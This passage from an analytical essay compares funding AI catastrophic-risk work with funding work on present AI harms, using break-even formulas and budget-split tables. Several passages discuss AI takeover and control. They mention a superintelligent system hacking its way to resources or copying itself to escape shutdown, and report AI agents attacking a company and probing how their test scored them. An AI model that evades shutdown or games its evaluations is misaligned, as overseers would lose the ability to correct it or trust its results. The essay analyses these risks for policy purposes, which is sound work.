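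The review would have to prevent about 12,000 such scandals to match the value of spending on catastrophic risk if the future holds 100 trillion people. It might do so if later AI systems permanently enforced the rules governments now adopt for automated decisions, but nobody has estimated how likely that is. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find that the standard arguments support only a minimal longtermism, centred on existential risk. They leave open whether concern for the far future is also a reason to fund a wider range of causes.

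### Which verdicts need future people

The table shows how large *N* must be, as a multiple of the living population, before catastrophe work does more good than each alternative. The figures are illustrative and based on the earlier costs per life, spending of $1 billion a year, and no lasting benefits from the alternatives.

| Forecast and elasticity | Health charities ($5,000) | Dutch review, favourable case ($116,000) | Scam-website removal ($1.05 million) |
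|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.01 | 50 | 2.2 | Already better |
| Superforecasters, 0.0001 | 5,000 | 220 | 24 |
| Surveyed researchers, 0.01 | 5 | Already better | Already better |
| Surveyed researchers, 0.0001 | 480 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Hubinger, 0.01 | Already better | Already better | Already better |
| Hubinger, 0.0001 | 24 | About 1 | Already better |

Counting a future of 100 trillion people multiplies *N* by about 12,000, which is enough for catastrophe work to do better than the health charities in every row. If we instead assume Thorstad's constant 20% risk, *N* is six times as large. On the surveyed researchers' forecast, that is just enough for catastrophe work to do better at the higher elasticity, but not at the lower one.

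Catastrophe work often has a higher expected value than most rich-country work on present harms, even without counting future people. The case for government spending on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on counting them either, since Shulman and Thornley's package passes its cost-benefit test without them and Jones makes only a modest allowance for them. Counting future people is usually necessary for catastrophe work to beat the health charities, unless the funder accepts a forecast as high as Hubinger's or one of the low published estimates of what it costs to reduce the risk by a basis point.

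Counting future generations gives a donor no reason to fund a project whose expected effect on catastrophic risk is zero, and it increases the estimated harm from a project that raises that risk.

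## Work that reduces both kinds of harm, and how to split a budget

Some work reduces both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, so counting only one of the benefits undervalues it. The break-even condition already allows for present-harm work that lowers the risk of catastrophe by a share *s* of what a dedicated dollar would achieve. Catastrophe work can have side benefits too. If a dollar of it also produces a share *t* of what that dollar would gain in the present-harm programme, the two options are equal when

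$$\frac{N\,p\,e}{S}+\frac{t}{c}=\frac{1}{c}+s\,\frac{N\,p\,e}{S}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^{*}=\frac{S}{e\,N\,c}\times\frac{1-t}{1-s}$$

If *s* and *t* are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the side benefits don't affect the choice. So a funder who credits a benefit audit with making AI companies more careful also has to look for side benefits of catastrophe work.

### How small a side effect can be

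At $100,000 per life-equivalent, the funder's $1 million gains 10 life-equivalents in the benefit programme. If the programme also lowered the probability of extinction by 1.2 in a billion, or about one 80,000th of a basis point, it would save another 10 lives in expectation, doubling its value. A side effect that small could also change which of two present-harm programmes she funds. A programme that costs $1 million per life-equivalent would do more good with her $1 million than one that costs $100,000 if it alone lowered the risk by slightly more than 1 in a billion.

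Nobody could detect an effect this small, so nobody could check a claim that a programme had produced it. A programme would lose everything it had gained if it raised the risk by 1.2 in a billion, perhaps because a clean audit encouraged a company to release its next model sooner. The funder should give credit for a side effect only if someone can explain how it would happen.

The benefit programme's side effect on catastrophic risk has to be far larger to make it better than dedicated catastrophe work. With a 5% risk, $1 billion of spending and an elasticity of 0.01, $1 million of dedicated work saves 4,100 lives, and the benefit programme would have to reduce the risk 99.8% as effectively to match it. At an elasticity of 0.0001, dedicated work saves 41 lives, and the programme would still have to be 76% as effective at reducing the risk. A small side effect changes which option is better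 only when the two are otherwise nearly equal. For example, if dedicated work saved 10.5 lives per $1 million, a 5% side effect would be enough.

### Whether fixing present failures prevents a catastrophe

Richards and colleagues think work on present harms can also do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. In their 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, they argue that a superintelligent AI could not destroy humanity without passing several "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. For instance, it would need people to supply its power and chips until someone had automated the whole economy, and it could not fire weapons that nobody had connected to it. To keep it from manipulating people into helping, Richards and colleagues would start by countering the scams and false information that AI already produces, using training and protective software as companies do against phishing.

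They also claim that prioritizing extinction prevention may get in the way of work on known harms, but that the reverse isn't true. In the formula, that would make *t* negative and *s* zero or more.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find little evidence that concern about extinction has crowded out other work. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and funding for AI ethics organisations continued. That funding might otherwise have grown faster, though, so some crowding out is still possible. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about a takeover. Richards and colleagues weaken the asymmetry they claim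 by conceding that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would probably help straight away.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligent system could hack its way to resources or copy itself before anyone shut it down. Stopping before anyone builds such a system is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. No leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023. OpenAI paused some training after the 2026 breaches, which is some evidence that companies will act at a checkpoint, but its agents had already attacked another company by then.

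Swoboda and colleagues treat a related case for relying on present-harm work separately, as the "Argument from Human Frailty". Frailty here means ordinary human limits such as ignorance, carelessness and greed, whether in the people who design AI, use it or regulate it. In condensed form, the argument runs:

1. AI can threaten human existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties reduces the threat.
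3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step because several research groups could each act responsibly, and their results could still be dangerous once others combined them. A defender could reply that combining the results carelessly is also a frailty, but if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. They also question the last step, because finding out which frailties matter may require studying takeover scenarios.

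The weakest assumption is that the failings behind today's harms are the same ones that would cause a catastrophe. Some look alike. The developers of the hospital algorithm told it to predict spending instead of illness, and people who fear misaligned AI worry about the same kind of mistake. Officials set aside warnings from their own lawyers about Robodebt and the Dutch benefit system, and managers at an AI company could set aside an engineer's warnings in the same way.

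But correcting the hospital algorithm changed nothing at a company that trains frontier models. Catastrophe could also come from a race between governments, which has no close equivalent in a benefits office. An auditor of benefit decisions can assume that the software isn't trying to pass the audit, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test scored them. People can correct a benefit system after it has done harm, but they may get only one chance with a superintelligent AI.

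Suppose that 30% of the catastrophe risk comes from managers who ignore internal warnings, and that a dollar spent on getting a benefits agency to heed its staff does 1% as much to change AI companies as a dollar spent on changing them directly. Then *s* is 0.3%. At an elasticity of 0.01, the side effect adds 12 lives to the 10 life-equivalents gained directly from spending $1 million on the programme. This more than doubles the programme's value, but the programme is still worth less than 1% as much as dedicated work. A law that protected staff in any organisation who reported a dangerous system would have a larger *s*, because it would also cover AI companies.

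### Catastrophe work that helps now

Protecting a model from theft makes it harder for a thief to strip out its safeguards and use it to design a pathogen or run voice-cloning scams. Requiring companies to report serious incidents could reveal both a loss of control over an AI system and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, made a similar point in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks the fixes needed in Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, resemble those that would stop a model from helping to make biological weapons. Both presumably require a system that detects when a conversation has become dangerous and intervenes.

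Side benefits matter most for measures that lower the risk of catastrophe only slightly. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) favors an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime, so he asks how much they would reduce the risk of extinction. If they would reduce it only slightly, their present benefits could still justify them.

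On the surveyed researchers' forecast, with an elasticity of 0.001 and spending of $1 billion a year, $1 million of catastrophe work saves about 4 lives. To match the benefit programme's 10 life-equivalents, the same work would also need to produce present benefits of about 6. Preventing roughly $59 million of fraud losses among people on average incomes would be enough, but that seems out of reach for $1 million. Preventing the deaths of four teenagers would also be enough, if each death meant the loss of 60 healthy years, and a safeguard that millions of people use might do that.

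### The best split of a whole budget

A government or very large foundation will rarely do best by funding only one kind of work, because returns fall as a field grows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked on research priorities at Oxford, explains why returns should often be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending produces about the same benefit.

He imagines a field with many problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and assumes that hard problems are no more valuable to solve than easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. If people solve the easiest first, each group of ten yields about the same total benefit as the one before but costs ten times as much.

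The logarithmic pattern doesn't depend much on how well people choose which problems to work on. In one example from *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. When total spending rises fivefold, the value of the next dollar falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt also finds support for the pattern in data on drug approvals and past research progress. The pattern is least reliable when a field is very new or nearly finished, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest.

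Let *H* be the expected harm at stake in a field, *e* its elasticity and *x* its spending. As in the break-even condition, the next dollar gains *He*/*x*. With logarithmic returns, *He* stays roughly constant as spending grows. If the next dollar gains more in one field than in the other, moving a dollar there does more good, so the best split makes the two gains equal:

$$\frac{H_1e_1}{x_1}=\frac{H_2e_2}{x_2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}=\frac{H_1e_1}{H_1e_1+H_2e_2}$$

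Each field's best share is proportional to the harm at stake multiplied by the elasticity. An example with invented inputs, which must all cover the same period, works as follows:

1. A 1% risk to 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 82 million lives. At an elasticity of 0.01, *He* is 820,000.
2. If present harms cost 5 million life-equivalents and their elasticity is 0.1, *He* is 500,000.
3. Catastrophe work should get 820,000 ÷ 1,320,000 of the budget, or 62%, and present-harm work 38%.

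This example favours present harms. At $10 million per life-equivalent, 5 million of them are worth $50 trillion. If the world spends $1 billion on reducing these harms, the inputs imply that the next life-equivalent costs $2,000, far less than even the most favourable estimate for the Dutch review ($19,000). If the next life-equivalent instead costs a more believable $100,000, *He* for present harms is 10,000. The table shows how the split changes.

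| Assumptions | Catastrophe work | Present-harm work |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 62% | 38% |
| Catastrophe elasticity of 0.001 | 14% | 86% |
| One future person counted for each living person | 77% | 23% |
| $100,000 per life-equivalent for present harms | 99% | 1% |
| $100,000 per life-equivalent and a catastrophe elasticity of 0.0001 | 45% | 55% |

Returns may also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tends to treat returns to its own grants as logarithmic, but it modelled GiveWell's returns as falling more slowly. In that model, the value of the next dollar is proportional to spending raised to the power −0.375, instead of the logarithm's −1. If both fields in the example followed this model, and the relative value of their next dollars at equal spending stayed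 the same, the split would be 79% to 21%. The better option should get a larger share when returns fall more slowly.

Another objection is that the benefits of different causes may multiply rather than add, since a fairer society is worth more if it survives. *When causes multiply* recommends splitting money by how much a 1% increase in each field would improve the whole outcome. That makes almost no difference here, because both harms are small compared with the total value of 8.2 billion lives. Treating survival and fairness as multipliers still gives a split of 62% to 38%.

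In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, would concentrate effort much more. He thinks AI is advancing so fast that governments will probably fail to prevent some very bad outcomes, such as an unjust economic transition, and must avoid the worst ones first. Concentrating effort makes sense if a measure achieves nothing without a full team, because two half-staffed efforts could then both fail. But if returns are logarithmic, the first dollars in a neglected field are so valuable that giving it nothing is always a mistake.

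### Why a small donor should pick one side

The 62% is a target for everyone's spending combined. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on each side. With the example's inputs, the funder's $1 million would save 820 lives through catastrophe work or gain 500 life-equivalents through present-harm work. Splitting it 62 to 38 would gain about 700 in total, so she should give it all to catastrophe work. Her gift lowers the value of the next dollar there by only 0.1%. She would have to give $640 million before the next dollar did as much good in present-harm work.

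If the world instead spent $1.5 billion on catastrophe work and $500 million on present harms, her $1 million would save about 550 lives if spent on catastrophe work or gain 1,000 life-equivalents if spent on present harms. She should then give everything to present harms, even though their ideal share of total spending is only 38%.

*Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997) makes the general argument against splitting donations, using the example of a donor who plans to give to both CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and the American Cancer Society. If CARE is her first choice, learning that a stranger has also given to it shouldn't change that. Her own gift is no larger a share of CARE's budget than the stranger's, so having made it gives her no reason to switch to the American Cancer Society for her next gift. Econlib (2008) allows an exception for donors who are both extremely rich and extremely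 generous.

*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small donor does the most good by giving to only one charity. For a small gift, the total good done is close to a linear function of the amount each charity receives, so it is highest when all the money goes to the charity that does the most good per extra dollar. Uncertainty about which charity that is isn't a reason to split, because the donor can use her best estimate for each. The proof fails if the charity is so small that her gift uses up its best opportunities, or if two projects each need a known sum to go ahead and she can complete the funding for both. It also fails if she gets satisfaction from supporting several causes.

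Rethink Priorities argues for diversification because models are imperfect and returns diminish. That makes sense for its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools many people's donations. Diminishing returns matter much less to one person with $1 million, unless thousands of others follow the same advice, since together they could overshoot the best split just as a single large donor could.

### Knowing which way to move

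Nobody knows the ideal split, but a funder may not need to know it. *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer*, an essay in the newsletter The Limestack, compares the problem to buying a painting. A collector who is sure a painting is worth more than its $5 million price can buy it without knowing whether it is worth $6 million or $100 million.

The essay reaches no conclusion on whether to delay superintelligent AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%. But it argues with fair confidence that policymakers should give AI safety more weight than they do now, because cheap measures such as legal protection for whistleblowers are still available. That confidence should fall as governments adopt those measures.

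A funder who isn't sure which row of the budget table is right can use the same reasoning. If catastrophe work now gets 5% of the money, every row implies that it should get more. If it already gets half, the rows differ on whether it should get more, and she has to decide which elasticity she believes.
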